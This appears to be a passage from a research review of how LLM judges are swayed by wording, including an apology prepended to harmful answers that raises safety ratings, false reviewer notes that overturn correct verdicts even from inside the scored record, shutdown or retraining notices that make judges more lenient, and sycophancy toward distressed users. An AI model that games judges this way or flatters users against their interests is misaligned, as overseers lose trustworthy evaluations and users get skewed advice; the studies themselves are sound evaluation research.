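These judges are now old, but newer models have a similar bias. In *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 conference papers in a more confident and a more cautious style. Six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then reviewed one version at a time and rated it from 1 to 10. The confident versions scored consistently higher across the models. Rewrites that imitated native or non-native English had much smaller effects that varied by model.

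The cautious versions probably account for most of the gap, because the rewriting changed them much more. They contained 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals, while the confident versions had only 1.3 more emphatic expressions per 1,000 words than the originals. The cautious style also weakened some claims. In one example, "while preserving" a paper's content became "while seeking to preserve" it. The cautious versions scored 0.895 on an automatic measure of factual consistency, compared with 0.965 for the confident ones. Removing the hedges and emphatic expressions raised the cautious score only to 0.935. Part of the lower rating may therefore be a fair response to weaker claims.

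### A penalty that came from bad templates

*Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (Datta and Baitalik, 2026), a follow-up to EMBER, shows how easily a faulty edit can be mistaken for bias in the judge. It tested GPT-4o mini, one of REGARD's two judges, on short factual answers in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English). Each answer had a plain, assertive version and a hedged one with a phrase such as "I think" or "probably".

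In Datta and Baitalik's pilot, the judge accepted 95% of the correct assertive answers but only 60% of the correct hedged ones. This apparently severe bias came from a test of just 80 items built from five questions, and the percentages represent 19 and 12 acceptances out of 20. When Datta and Baitalik read the errors, they found that some hedged templates were unnatural or ambiguous, especially in Hindi. They rewrote the templates and expanded the test to 320 questions and 5,120 items. The judge then accepted 99.84% of the correct assertive answers and 99.92% of the correct hedged ones.

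The pairwise result still held after the repairs. The judge received a question, a reference answer and two candidate answers in random order, and could choose either candidate or declare a tie.

| Pair (1,280 of each) | Assertive answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both incorrect | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged answer correct, assertive answer incorrect | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

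The judge could declare a tie, and did so for 89% of the pairs in which both answers were wrong. But when both were right, it chose the assertive one almost every time. Style almost never outweighed a factual error. Datta and Baitalik suggest that assertive answers may look more like the reference answer, so the preference may not extend to other kinds of text.

The near-perfect pointwise result may not carry over to emotion scores, because the judge had only the easy task of deciding whether a short answer matched a reference. Hedges could have slightly lowered the probability of a "yes" without ever changing the verdict to "no". A shift that small can show up on an emotion scale, which has many possible scores between its ends. The study also had no human raters and used GPT-4o mini as its only judge.

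Bad word lists can mislead researchers in the same way as bad templates. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (2026) studied 124,000 conference reviews, and in a first analysis promotional language seemed to count against a paper. But 71.8% of the list of promotional words turned out to be standard vocabulary, and the effect for the genuinely promotional words was indistinguishable from chance (*p* = 0.27). Anyone who counts importance markers in REGARD's answers could make the same mistake with a word such as "significant".

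### How a small preference changes a verdict

A slight bias toward assertive wording in the judge could explain both of Datta and Baitalik's results. In pointwise judging, the bias shifts a score by an amount that may be too small to notice. Pairwise judging depends only on the difference between the two texts, so even a tiny bias decides the winner when they are otherwise equal.

Suppose a marker adds 0.05 to a text's score on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge's comparison varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.02. The chance that the marked text wins then depends on how much higher the plain text scored before the edit.

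| Plain text's lead before the edit | Chance that the other text wins before it gets the marker | Chance after it gets the marker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 1% | 50% |
| 0.10 | Almost 0 | 1% |
| 0.50 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

The marker adds 0.05 in every row. Pointwise judging would show this same small increase each time, but in pairwise judging the marker may barely affect the verdict or almost entirely decide it, depending on the other text. A high rate of changed verdicts can therefore mean that the judge has a strong preference, or just that the researchers chose closely matched texts.

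In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) measured both situations in an experiment on safety ratings. They tested 11 judges on answers to 576 prompts about subjects such as misinformation and self-harm. They added "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" to the start of an answer that then responded anyway, for example by writing tweets that promote a conspiracy theory. The apology doesn't make such an answer safer, but real refusals often begin with one.

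In the first test, each judge compared answers with identical copies that had the apology added at the start, so the right verdict was a tie. Nine of the 11 judges favoured the apologetic version, most of them strongly. Its net win rate, which is its percentage of wins minus its percentage of losses, ranged from −49 for Command R to +97 for GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4o mini at +76.

The second test compared answers from two different models, with the apology added to all of one model's answers. The apology changed that model's win rate by between −8 and +15 points. The change was +12 points for GPT-4o mini, which could easily put the wrong model first. The effect was much smaller than in the first test, as expected from the table above, because answers from different models usually differ in other ways. It was still far larger than chance variation, since repeating the comparisons without any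 edit changed win rates by at most 0.6 points.

In EMBER, Llama-3-70B lost only 3 points of accuracy when judging hedged answers one at a time. When it compared answers from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, it chose GPT-4o's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after hedges were added to them. The two tasks were different, and the judge had a reference answer only in the first, so the format may not explain the whole contrast. But the 58.6% result suggests that many of the pairs were close, and a small penalty matters most in close pairs.

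### Emotional tone and fake sources

The largest changes came from an experiment that added emotion. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CALM, a framework that tests judges for 12 kinds of bias. For one of them, GPT-4 Turbo rewrote answers to maths and science questions in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. Six judges then compared each rewritten answer with another answer to the same question. The judges also repeated the comparison without any edit, which provides a baseline that EMBER's switch rate lacks. On these questions, GPT-4o changed only 0.2% of its verdicts on the repeat.

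| Tone added | GPT-4o verdicts that changed when the better answer got the tone | When the worse answer got it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 27% | 3% |
| Sad | 66% | 2% |
| Angry | 76% | 1% |
| Fearful | 65% | 1% |

Four of the other five judges showed a similar pattern. ChatGPT, the weakest judge, was steadier, changing 34–36% of its verdicts when the better answer was reworded to sound sad, angry or fearful.

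The two columns differ because of the pairwise format. A judge that penalizes emotional wording can reverse its verdict when the better answer is made emotional, but not when the worse answer is, since that answer was already losing. If the team had edited only the worse answers, GPT-4o would have looked almost perfectly robust to tone.

It isn't clear that the changes Ye and colleagues count as bias are errors. One of their examples is an answer about which of two decimals is larger, rewritten to include a lament about "the cruelty of reality". Most people would presumably prefer the plain version too, though the study didn't ask any. The results do show that judges respond to emotional tone, which a judge scoring arousal has to do, because an angry tone should raise the score.

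CALM's test of fake citations shows why a baseline matters. The test added an invented book, quotation or web address to answers from a different set of questions, on which the judges were less consistent even without edits. GPT-4 Turbo changed 15–16% of its verdicts after the edit, only slightly more than the 14% it changed with no edit. The effect was larger for GPT-4o, which changed 19–25% of its verdicts compared with 7–8% at baseline, and larger still for ChatGPT.

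These rates don't show the direction of the changes. Ye and colleagues describe a judge that openly favoured an answer because of its fake citation. But when Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added fake sources to answers that judges compared for safety, those answers' win rates didn't rise with any judge, and with some they fell by up to 8 points. The difference may come from what the judges were scoring. A citation makes an ordinary answer look better researched, but a false claim about a conspiracy may be more harmful if it appears to come from Wikipedia.

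### Marker words on a graded scale

REGARD's judges score one text at a time on a graded scale, so pointwise experiments with graded scores are the closest match. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, ran one on search results. Four small open models rated how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). The team took passages that both people and the models had rated as irrelevant and added one sentence at the beginning. There were three kinds of sentence, which for the query "do goldfish grow" were as follows:

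- **Meaning without the words.** The sentence answers the query without using its terms, by stating that "these orange cyprinids" keep growing throughout their lives.
- **Words without the meaning.** The sentence mentions "goldfish" and "grow" as an example of how words group together in text data.
- **The query itself.** The sentence is just "do goldfish grow".

This design separates wording from content more cleanly than the others, because each can appear without the other. The sentence that answered the query usually scored 1 or 2 and rarely 3. The models evidently detected the answer, though they might have rated it higher if it had used the usual words. The empty sentence with the right words raised Gemma-3-4B's ratings about as much as the real answer did, while Qwen-3-8B still mostly gave 0. Repeating the query had the largest effect. Gemma rated most of the irrelevant passages as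 perfectly relevant, but Qwen and Mistral-7B were fairly resistant.

Every passage started with a rating of 0, so its rating could only rise, and the team had no control sentence on an unrelated subject. But Qwen's ratings hardly changed when the query words appeared in an empty sentence, so an extra sentence doesn't automatically raise the score. The models also didn't react to every change of form, since rewriting passages in the active or the passive voice had nearly identical effects.

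In *Surface or Substance?*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, Al-Amodi (2026) had GPT-4o mini rate 63 abstracts of machine-learning papers from 1 to 100. The model rated each abstract three times before an edit and three times after. In 36 abstracts, Al-Amodi replaced numbers with words, so that "a balanced accuracy of 86.6%±4.0%" became "high balanced accuracy", and the average rating fell by 1.97 points. In the other 27, which had no numbers, he added some from the full paper, and the average rose by 1.64 points. Repeated ratings of an unchanged abstract were nearly always identical, so random variation in the model's ratings doesn't explain either result.

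However, the edit changes information as well as wording. A reader learns more from "86.6% accuracy" than from "high accuracy", and a careful reviewer might reward that. In the second result, another language model also wrote the added text, and the judge may have scored it higher just for its style. Al-Amodi therefore puts more weight on the first result. Even in that result, accepted papers lost only 0.45 points on average, which could be due to chance.

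Novelty claims are the closest thing to importance words that anyone has studied on a large scale. In *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) compared ChatGPT's quality ratings of journal abstracts that contained phrases such as "the first attempt" or "an innovative approach" with its ratings of abstracts that didn't, using about 99,000 abstracts in total. Abstracts with such a phrase averaged 0.08 to 0.11 points higher on a scale from 1 to 4, depending on the broad field. The gap was larger for originality than for significance or rigour in 30 of 34 narrower fields. But nobody edited these abstracts, and papers that claim to be new are probably more novel on average, so part of the gap may reflect the research rather than the wording.

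Kousha and Thelwall also summarise experiments in which researchers did edit the claims. In one, with 120 conference submissions and five LLM reviewers, more assertive claims of novelty generally raised the ratings and more cautious ones lowered them, though the effects varied by model. In another, with 80 rejected papers, ratings rose when researchers rewrote the abstracts to stress novelty or to overclaim, but also when they only rephrased them. Some of the rise in ratings after bolder claims may therefore come from the rephrasing itself. To separate the two effects, an experiment on importance markers would need a rephrased version without any markers.

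### Direction and size

| Edit | What the judges scored | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge added to a correct answer (EMBER) | Correctness, one answer at a time | Acceptance changed by between −47 and +2 points |
| Hedge added to a correct answer, after template repairs | Correctness, one answer at a time | No meaningful change |
| Hedge added to one of two correct answers | Correctness, in pairs | Assertive answer won 99.7% of the time |
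| Apology added to one model's answers | Safety, in pairs | Win rate changed by between −8 and +15 points |
| Anger added to the better answer | Answer quality, in pairs | 36–76% of verdicts changed |
| Query added to an irrelevant passage | Relevance, from 0 to 3 | Mostly 3 with the most affected judge, much less with two others |
| Numbers removed from an abstract | Paper quality, from 1 to 100 | Fell by 2 points |

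Several words raised the score for a quality that they usually accompany, as apologies did for safety and query words did for relevance. Changes with no such link, such as switching between active and passive voice, had little effect. The shortcut explanation predicts this pattern, which is the best argument for extending these results to emotion, because importance words usually accompany intense writing and courteous words usually accompany approval. But there are exceptions. Fake sources didn't raise safety ratings, although sources often accompany safe answers to questions about misinformation, and EMBER's confident phrases made judges slightly *less* likely to accept correct answers.

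The effect sizes are harder to apply to REGARD. Al-Amodi's result comes from one of REGARD's own judges, but a fall of 1.97 points is only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. REGARD's smallest error, for Lotfi Zadeh, was 0.25, so if importance words had an effect of 0.02, they would explain less than a tenth of that error.

But GPT-4o mini gave nearly all the abstracts similar ratings, with averages between 82 and 84. The ratings of the 36 abstracts had a standard deviation of 2.89 before the edit, so a fall of 1.97 is about two-thirds of a standard deviation. If REGARD's arousal scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, the same fraction would be 0.10, or 40% of the Zadeh error. The two conversions differ by a factor of five, and there is no good reason to trust either. Gemma's ratings in the relevance experiment often moved across the whole scale, so an effect as large as REGARD's errors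 is at least possible for some judges.

The effect of wording also varies between judge models, which makes it harder to predict. The same hedges halved one model's acceptance of correct answers but barely affected a larger model from the same family. Results for Gemma or Llama are therefore weak evidence about the Qwen model that REGARD used, and results for smaller Qwen models are only slightly better evidence.

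### The missing test on emotion scales

A brief search found no experiment that added importance words or diplomatic phrasing to a text and had judges score its valence, arousal or dominance. The experiments described so far scored correctness, safety, relevance or quality, so REGARD's explanation of its errors is supported only by analogy.

Some studies come close. *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) used language models to rewrite arguments so that they evoked less emotion but kept their meaning. This is almost the right edit, but the study measured how convincing the arguments were. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (2026) tested five levels of politeness, from rude to deferential, but varied the instructions to the judge rather than the texts it scored.

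*Using AI to replicate human experimental results* (2025) compared how people and GPT-4 rated the valence of verbs of motion in physical and metaphorical sentences. Fast verbs, such as "fly" and "zoom", got more positive ratings in metaphors, and slow ones, such as "drag" and "creep", got more negative ratings. GPT-4's ratings shifted in the same directions as people's, and the rank correlation between the two was 0.96. But GPT-4 rated slow verbs in physical sentences as much less pleasant than people did, with an average of 3.14 compared with 4.56. A verb of motion is also part of what a sentence describes, unlike a phrase such as "enormous contribution" in front of a list of papers.

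The analogy is better for importance markers than for diplomatic phrasing. Novelty claims resemble importance markers and appear to raise ratings for originality, a related quality. The apology experiment does not isolate diplomatic phrasing, because its apology also claims to refuse a request, which bears directly on safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tested a closing line that offered further help, which is a purer courtesy. On answers from different models, it changed win rates by no more than 2 points, and not at all with GPT-4o mini as the judge. This is weak evidence against the idea that judges reward politeness of any kind, though a judge might still treat politeness as approval when it scores valence.

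Emotion scales also need a human comparison more than the other tasks do, because people's own ratings of how warm or intense a text is may move with the wording, as they did for the verbs of motion. Only the excess marker effect, the part of the judge's shift beyond the human one, would then count as an error. People deciding whether an answer is correct can ignore a hedge, and in EMBER they did.

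## How urgency, stakes and the wording of the question move a judge

In the experiments so far, researchers edited the text that the judge scored. A judge also receives wording around that text, such as instructions, a question and sometimes notes from earlier reviewers. REGARD's crisis wording was in the scored text, an answer about the 1992 elections in Tajikistan. The judge contract was the same for every answer, so it alone can't explain why the judges scored that answer so much worse than most others.

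Experiments on the wording of the instructions are still relevant, because a language model receives the instructions and the scored text as one sequence of tokens. A phrase in the instructions that changes the judge's scores might also change them when it appears in the scored text.

### Consequences for the model being judged

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested whether the stakes of a verdict influence the judge. They collected 1,520 chatbot responses and had three judges label each one safe or unsafe. The responses included good safety advice, refusals, openly harmful material and deliberately ambiguous answers. One ambiguous response explains which household cleaners release toxic vapour when mixed, but doesn't warn against mixing them.

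Each judge labelled the same responses under four system prompts (standing instructions given before the task), for 18,240 judgments in total. One prompt was neutral. The other three each added a different short notice about the model that had written the responses: it would be retrained if its scores were consistently low, permanently shut down if its scores were low, or released to millions of users if its scores were high.

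The judges mostly became more lenient. In the most widely quoted result, DeepSeek-R1-32B labelled 33.1% of one set of ambiguous responses unsafe under the neutral prompt but 23.3% with the notice about release, a fall of 9.8 percentage points. The paper's abstract wrongly links this figure to the warnings about low scores, which never lowered the rate by more than 7.1 points on the two safety benchmarks. The 9.8-point fall is also the largest in 72 comparisons, so chance probably exaggerates it.

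Averaging the detailed results over the three judges and four kinds of response gives much smaller changes.

| Notice | Change in responses labelled unsafe, HarmBench (points) | Change, WildGuard (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Low scores lead to retraining | −3.2 | −1.1 |
| Low scores lead to shutdown | −2.0 | −0.7 |
| High scores lead to wide release | −2.8 | +0.4 |

In their summary, Gupta and colleagues report average falls of 2.2 to 3.5 points for each judge and notice across both benchmarks, but their detailed results work out to only 0.3 to 2.6 points. Contrary to their prediction, the effect was weaker for shutdown than for retraining. The experiment comes closest to testing urgency in the shutdown notice, which calls the evaluation a "critical safety audit".

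The effect of the notice about release is the hardest to explain. The notice should have made the judges stricter, since a mistake could affect millions of people, but on HarmBench they became more lenient. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training has made models avoid conflict whenever the stakes seem high. But any extra paragraph may have changed the verdicts. The experiment had no placebo, such as a notice that the evaluation was routine, so it can't distinguish the two explanations.

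A placebo matters because judges react to harmless changes in their instructions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two equivalent versions of a judging prompt produced different majority verdicts on several of ten questions. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that longer, more detailed prompts made judges stricter, lowering the leniency rate from 81.3% to 52.4%. The notices made judges more lenient, so length alone probably doesn't explain their effect, but the wording or the label "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" still could.

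The warnings about low scores didn't always make the judges more lenient, either. On MT-Bench's ordinary questions, they made two of the judges label refusals unsafe more often, by 6 to 11 points. The third judge had only about ten usable refusals. Refusing an ordinary question is unhelpful, so the warnings may have made the judges penalize a fault they would otherwise have overlooked.

Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for signs that it had taken the notices into account, and found none in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning can't reveal this bias. But their search terms included "production" and "consequence", which should occasionally appear in reasoning about dangerous chemicals even if the notices had no influence, so a count of zero may mean that the search didn't work.

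### Asking the question the other way round

A researcher's choice of question can also influence a judge. A consistent judge that answers yes to "Does this seem fine?" should answer no to "Does this seem problematic?" In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 14 judges on pairs of opposite questions, such as whether a text was toxic and whether it was non-toxic. The four tasks covered truthfulness, toxicity, grammar and whether a response gave usable help with a prohibited goal.

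Every judge gave contradictory answers on some items. The table also shows each family's tilt, which is the percentage of "yes" answers minus 50. A consistent judge answers "yes" to exactly one question in each pair, so its tilt is zero.

| Judges | Contradictory pairs | Tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Four OpenAI models | 5.7–7.6% | 0.6–1.4 points towards "no" |
| Four Llama models | 7.9–66.3% | 0.2–2.4 points towards "yes" |
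| Six Qwen 2.5 models | 7.0–59.5% | From 18.2 points towards "no" to 2.2 towards "yes" |

Random variation explains little of this inconsistency, at least for GPT-5-mini. The model gave contradictory answers to 5.7% of the opposite questions, but when Hwang and colleagues repeated the same question three times, its answers differed on only 0.8% of items.

The tilt is half the difference between the percentage of pairs that get two yeses and the percentage that get two noes, so the two kinds of contradiction partly cancel and the tilts look small. From the published figures, GPT-5 said no to both questions on about 3.7% of items and yes to both on 1.0%, while Llama 3.3 70B said yes to both on about 6.6% and no to both on 1.8%. The preferred answer therefore differs between these models, though most of their answers were consistent.

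A judge can justify opposite answers about the same text, as GPT-5 did with a response describing a video game that glorified violence against civilians. When asked whether the response gave concrete guidance for making such a game, GPT-5 answered yes and cited specific design elements. When asked whether the response *avoided* concrete guidance, it also answered yes, on the grounds that the description was too generic.

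Some of the contradictions may come from trouble with negation rather than from a bias towards agreeing or disagreeing. This seems especially likely for the smallest models, a few of which contradicted themselves more often than they would have by guessing at random.

Emotion scales don't have a yes-or-no answer to favour, and REGARD's rubric names both ends of each scale, which may help. But the same check is possible if a judge rates how powerful a target appears and, in a separate run, how powerless it appears. The two ratings should add up to 1. If both came out at 0.3 for the Tajik answer, the question's wording would be part of the problem.

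### Distressed users

If crisis wording works by making a model more sympathetic, its effects should also appear when a user is upset. Shin, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, tested this with simulated users who were about to make a rash decision. One was a 29-year-old office worker who wanted to quit and write full time. The worker had about 500 followers, earned $75 a month from writing and had six months of savings.

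Six commercial models each responded to three such users in three versions of the conversation. A judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then scored from 0 to 100 how strongly the responses endorsed the plan.

| Version | Average endorsement |
|---|---|
| All the facts in one message | 12.2 |
| The same facts over several messages | 18.6 |
| The same facts over several messages, with distress | 31.5 |

Distress raised endorsement of the plans by 12.9 points beyond the effect of a longer conversation. Endorsement rose significantly for five of the six models, with the largest increase, 22.6 points, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by 3.1 points for Claude Opus 4.8, which could be due to chance. One of Claude's responses included a question about whether the user was drawn to the new life or just wanted to escape the old one.

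The increase doesn't necessarily mean the advice got worse, for two reasons. First, distress can be relevant information. The would-be writer says "I really don't think I can hold on" without writing, and a good adviser might reasonably consider what staying in the job would do to them. Second, the score measures warmth as well as endorsement. One of its eight items is a supportive tone, and raising that item from its minimum to its maximum would add 12.5 points by itself, nearly the whole effect. The real change in tone was presumably smaller, but some of the increase may come only from a kinder tone.

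The judge could have exaggerated this effect by treating comforting phrases as approval, much as REGARD's judges may have done with diplomatic phrasing. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found a similar increase of 13.9 points, but it could have made the same mistake. Two people scored 72 of the responses, and their average scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the judge's. Shin and colleagues didn't use those ratings to re-estimate the effect of distress, so it isn't clear how large the effect would be if people did the scoring.

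Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, measured a change in judgment more directly, using posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. Seven models first assessed each post as an account by an unnamed narrator, then responded to it as a message from the user. The models dropped between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) of their critical judgments when the post was presented as the user's own.

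That comparison changes two things at once, because only the first prompt requested an assessment, and a model may leave out criticism that nobody asked for. The effect of emotion is easier to isolate, since Li and colleagues added information about the user's feelings while leaving the second task unchanged. Most models then withheld more criticism, especially from lonely or distressed users. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of withholding criticism rose by 17 to 25 percentage points.

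Emotion can also change an explicit verdict. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, asked nine open-weight models who was in the wrong in posts from the same forum. The forum's users had blamed the poster in every case. Adding a line of emotional pressure before an unchanged post made several models side with the poster more often.

All these experiments involve a user whom the model might try to please or comfort. REGARD's judges scored answers about third parties, and nobody in the prompt was upset. Their task was closer to assessing the unnamed narrator, the condition in which Li and colleagues' models were most critical.

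### Emotion before a factual question

Emotional wording matters much less when a question has a definite answer. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put sentences such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" before questions from six benchmarks, and accuracy usually changed little. On school mathematics problems, none of the six emotions changed any of the four models' accuracy by more than 1.8 points. On medical questions, "extremely afraid" had little more effect than "afraid".

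Rewording the mathematics problems themselves hurt accuracy more, lowering it by 1.3 to 7.8 points. The rewording may have made some problems unclear, but the drop is another reason to compare emotional wording with a neutral change.

The results varied more on SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about people's motives and reactions, but no emotion consistently helped or hurt performance. Zhao and colleagues suggest that emotional context matters more when a task is social. Scoring the emotion in a text is closer to a social task than to arithmetic, so the stable mathematics results are weak evidence that emotion scores would also be stable.

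The stakes experiment fits this pattern, since scores for the ambiguous responses usually shifted most. If surrounding wording has more influence when the score is uncertain, arousal and dominance scores should shift more than valence scores, because people agree less about arousal and dominance. None of these experiments tested that prediction.

### A false note from a reviewer

A judge can go wrong even when it has decisive evidence. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave judges the record of an AI agent's work and tools to check the result, such as access to the database the agent had edited. In one case, the agent was asked to add 200 customer records. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and passed the work with a confidence of 0.99.

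The team then added a false note that a domain expert had found the work unsuccessful. The judge ran much the same checks and again found all 200 records, but it failed the work with a confidence of 0.70, writing that it deferred to the expert. Its earlier confidence of 0.99 was in a pass, so the change is larger than a drop in a single score from 0.99 to 0.70.

Across five datasets, the notes always contradicted the judge's original verdict. The table covers the cases in which that verdict had been correct.

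| Judge | Correct verdicts without a note | Overturned by the false note |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 731 | 11% |
| Qwen3-235B | 707 | 24% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 691 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 747 | 38% |

Opus, the most accurate judge without the notes, was also the most easily misled by them. Even a much weaker note, whose writer admitted having "only skimmed" the work, overturned an average of 11% of correct verdicts. Some of those verdicts might have changed on a rerun anyway, although each was the majority of three runs.

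Brown and colleagues also varied the wording of the note. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to mark which kinds of error appeared in a failed piece of work. When an expert's note said that the errors were present, the model marked 65% of the kinds it had previously left unmarked. The figure was 22% when the note said that the expert had flagged the errors but someone should verify them. It was 62% when the note used the word "definitely" and 22% when it used "possibly". A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as a placebo of equal length.

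So the judge responded mainly to what the note claimed, and confident wording made the claim more persuasive. This suggests another explanation for REGARD's Tajik error. Crisis wording often contains a claim, for example that a state is falling apart, and the judges may have given that claim too much weight when they scored dominance, rather than reacting to an alarming tone.

Notes can also shift graded scores. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight judges score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included a random earlier score below 4. Seven judges scored the texts lower in that condition, by 0.03 to 0.71 points. The largest shift, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, equals 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with REGARD's error of 0.70 for the Tajik elections. All the earlier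 scores were low, so the experiment doesn't show whether a high one would have raised the judges' scores.

### Does the effect carry over to the scored text?

Brown and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that wording inside the material under evaluation can also sway a judge. When they moved their false note from the instructions into the middle of the agent's record, it was about half as effective but still changed some verdicts. The effect of words in the instructions may therefore overstate the effect of the same words in the material. But the note was a verdict on the work, which is quite different from crisis wording in a description of an election.

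The direction of the effect is even harder to carry over. Notices about stakes mostly made judges more lenient, and distressed users got more endorsement. False notes changed verdicts in both directions, though on four of the five datasets it was easier to make a judge fail good work than pass bad work. REGARD's crisis wording supposedly made its subject seem less powerful. Leniency wouldn't predict that, because a judge can sympathize with a target and still see it as powerless, as with disaster victims. So these experiments don't establish a single "crisis effect" that would explain the Tajik score.

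A direct test would put the same crisis sentence in the scored text for some runs and in the instructions for others, with a neutral sentence of equal length as a control in each place. If the crisis sentence lowered the dominance score in both places, the judge would probably be reacting to the mood of the whole prompt. If it lowered the score only when placed in the scored text, the judge would be treating it as information about the target, and human ratings of the same versions could show whether the judge overweighted it.

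## How to detect a judge that scores markers

Testing REGARD's explanation of its three errors directly would not be difficult. It requires texts in which the marker and the content vary independently, and human ratings of the same versions the judge scores.

### Four versions of each text

A paired edit, such as EMBER's added hedges, shows whether a marker changes a score. It doesn't show how strongly the judge responds to the marker compared with the content. A crossed design measures both, using four versions of each story. For importance markers and arousal, one invented story might look like this:

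| | No marker | Importance marker |
|---|---|---|
| Weak content | She published eleven papers on soil drainage. | She made an enormous contribution to her field, publishing eleven papers on soil drainage. |
| Strong content | She published eleven papers on soil drainage, dictating the last from a hospital bed two days before she died. | She made an enormous contribution to her field, publishing eleven papers on soil drainage, dictating the last from a hospital bed two days before she died. |

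The strong versions name no emotion, like Keeman's vignettes, so a judge has to infer the intensity from the events. The test then has five steps:

1. Choose one marker and the scale it supposedly distorts, and decide in advance how large an effect would matter.
2. Write the stories about invented people and places. Vary the marker's wording, so that the result doesn't depend on one adjective.
3. Have people who won't be rating the stories check that the marked and plain versions report the same facts.
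4. Give the raters and the judge the same rubric. Each rater should see only one version of a story, since anyone who saw two would notice the edit. The judge should score each version in a separate request, several times.
5. Fit the equation below twice, once to the judge's scores and once to people's.

score = b0 + b1 × marker + b2 × content + b3 × marker × content

Marker is 1 if the text contains the marker and 0 if it doesn't, and content is 1 if strong and 0 if weak. The coefficient b0 is the average score of texts with weak content and no marker, b1 is the effect of the marker when the content is weak, and b2 is the effect of strong content when there is no marker. The coefficient b3 is how much the marker effect changes when the content is strong.

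Suppose the average arousal scores come out as follows:

| | Weak, plain | Weak, marked | Strong, plain | Strong, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| People | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

For the judge, b1 is 0.20, b2 is 0.35 and b3 is −0.10. For people, b1 is 0.05, b2 is 0.45 and b3 is zero. The strong form of the wording view predicts a b2 near zero, so these results would refute it. They would support the weaker form, because the phrase "enormous contribution" raises the judge's score more than half as much as the deathbed does, but raises people's scores only a ninth as much.

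The content effect, b2, also shows whether the test works. If b2 is small for people, the strong stories aren't strong enough. If it is small only for the judge, the judge is barely responding to the emotional content, which is a bigger problem than scoring markers. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) describes a similar check using answers already known to be right or wrong. On a scale of 1 to 5, judges gave the right answers an average of 3.91 and the wrong ones 2.32. When the judges also received the correct answer, the gap more than doubled, to 4.90 against 1.60. Emotion has no answer key, so human ratings have to take its place.

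The interaction, b3, is easy to misread because scores can't go above 1. If a strong text already scores 0.95, a marker can add at most 0.05, and b3 will be negative even if the judge responds to the marker in the same way everywhere. Rounding can create interactions too. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) simulated answers whose underlying effects added together without interacting, then rounded them to whole numbers on a limited scale. In 19 of 20 settings, its test detected interactions more often than the 5% expected by chance.

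One remedy is to repeat the analysis without texts near either end of the scale. Kapetanovic and colleagues excluded the texts at the ceiling when they reanalyzed their experiment with earlier scores, where drops tended to be larger near the top. Scores still fell by an average of 0.23 points out of 5, so the ceiling couldn't account for the whole effect.

### Subtracting the human change

People's scores also rise slightly in this example, so the judge's error is only the excess marker effect:

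excess marker effect = (J1 − J0) − (H1 − H0)

J and H are the average scores from the judge and from people, with the marker (1) and without it (0). For the weak stories above, the judge's score rises from 0.30 to 0.50 and people's from 0.25 to 0.30. The excess is therefore 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15, compared with 0.05 for the strong stories.

The judge scores the marked weak version 0.20 higher than people do. It also scores the plain version 0.05 too high, and subtracting this constant offset leaves an excess of 0.15 that comes from the marker. For crisis framing and dominance, the excess would be negative if the judge lowered its scores more than people did.

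The size of the two changes matters as well as their direction. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people preferred stories from reasoning models in 55.2% of comparisons, and an LLM judge did so in 98.3%. Comparing direction alone would miss this gap, because both preferred the reasoning models.

*A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) found the same kind of difference in ratings of computer code. A judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.77 with a person's, but the gap between raw and improved code was 2.8 times as large in the judge's scores as in the person's. Two sets of scores can therefore have a good rank correlation and still differ greatly in effect size. The comparison used only one human rater and 20 pairs, so it can't show whether the judge or the person was wrong.

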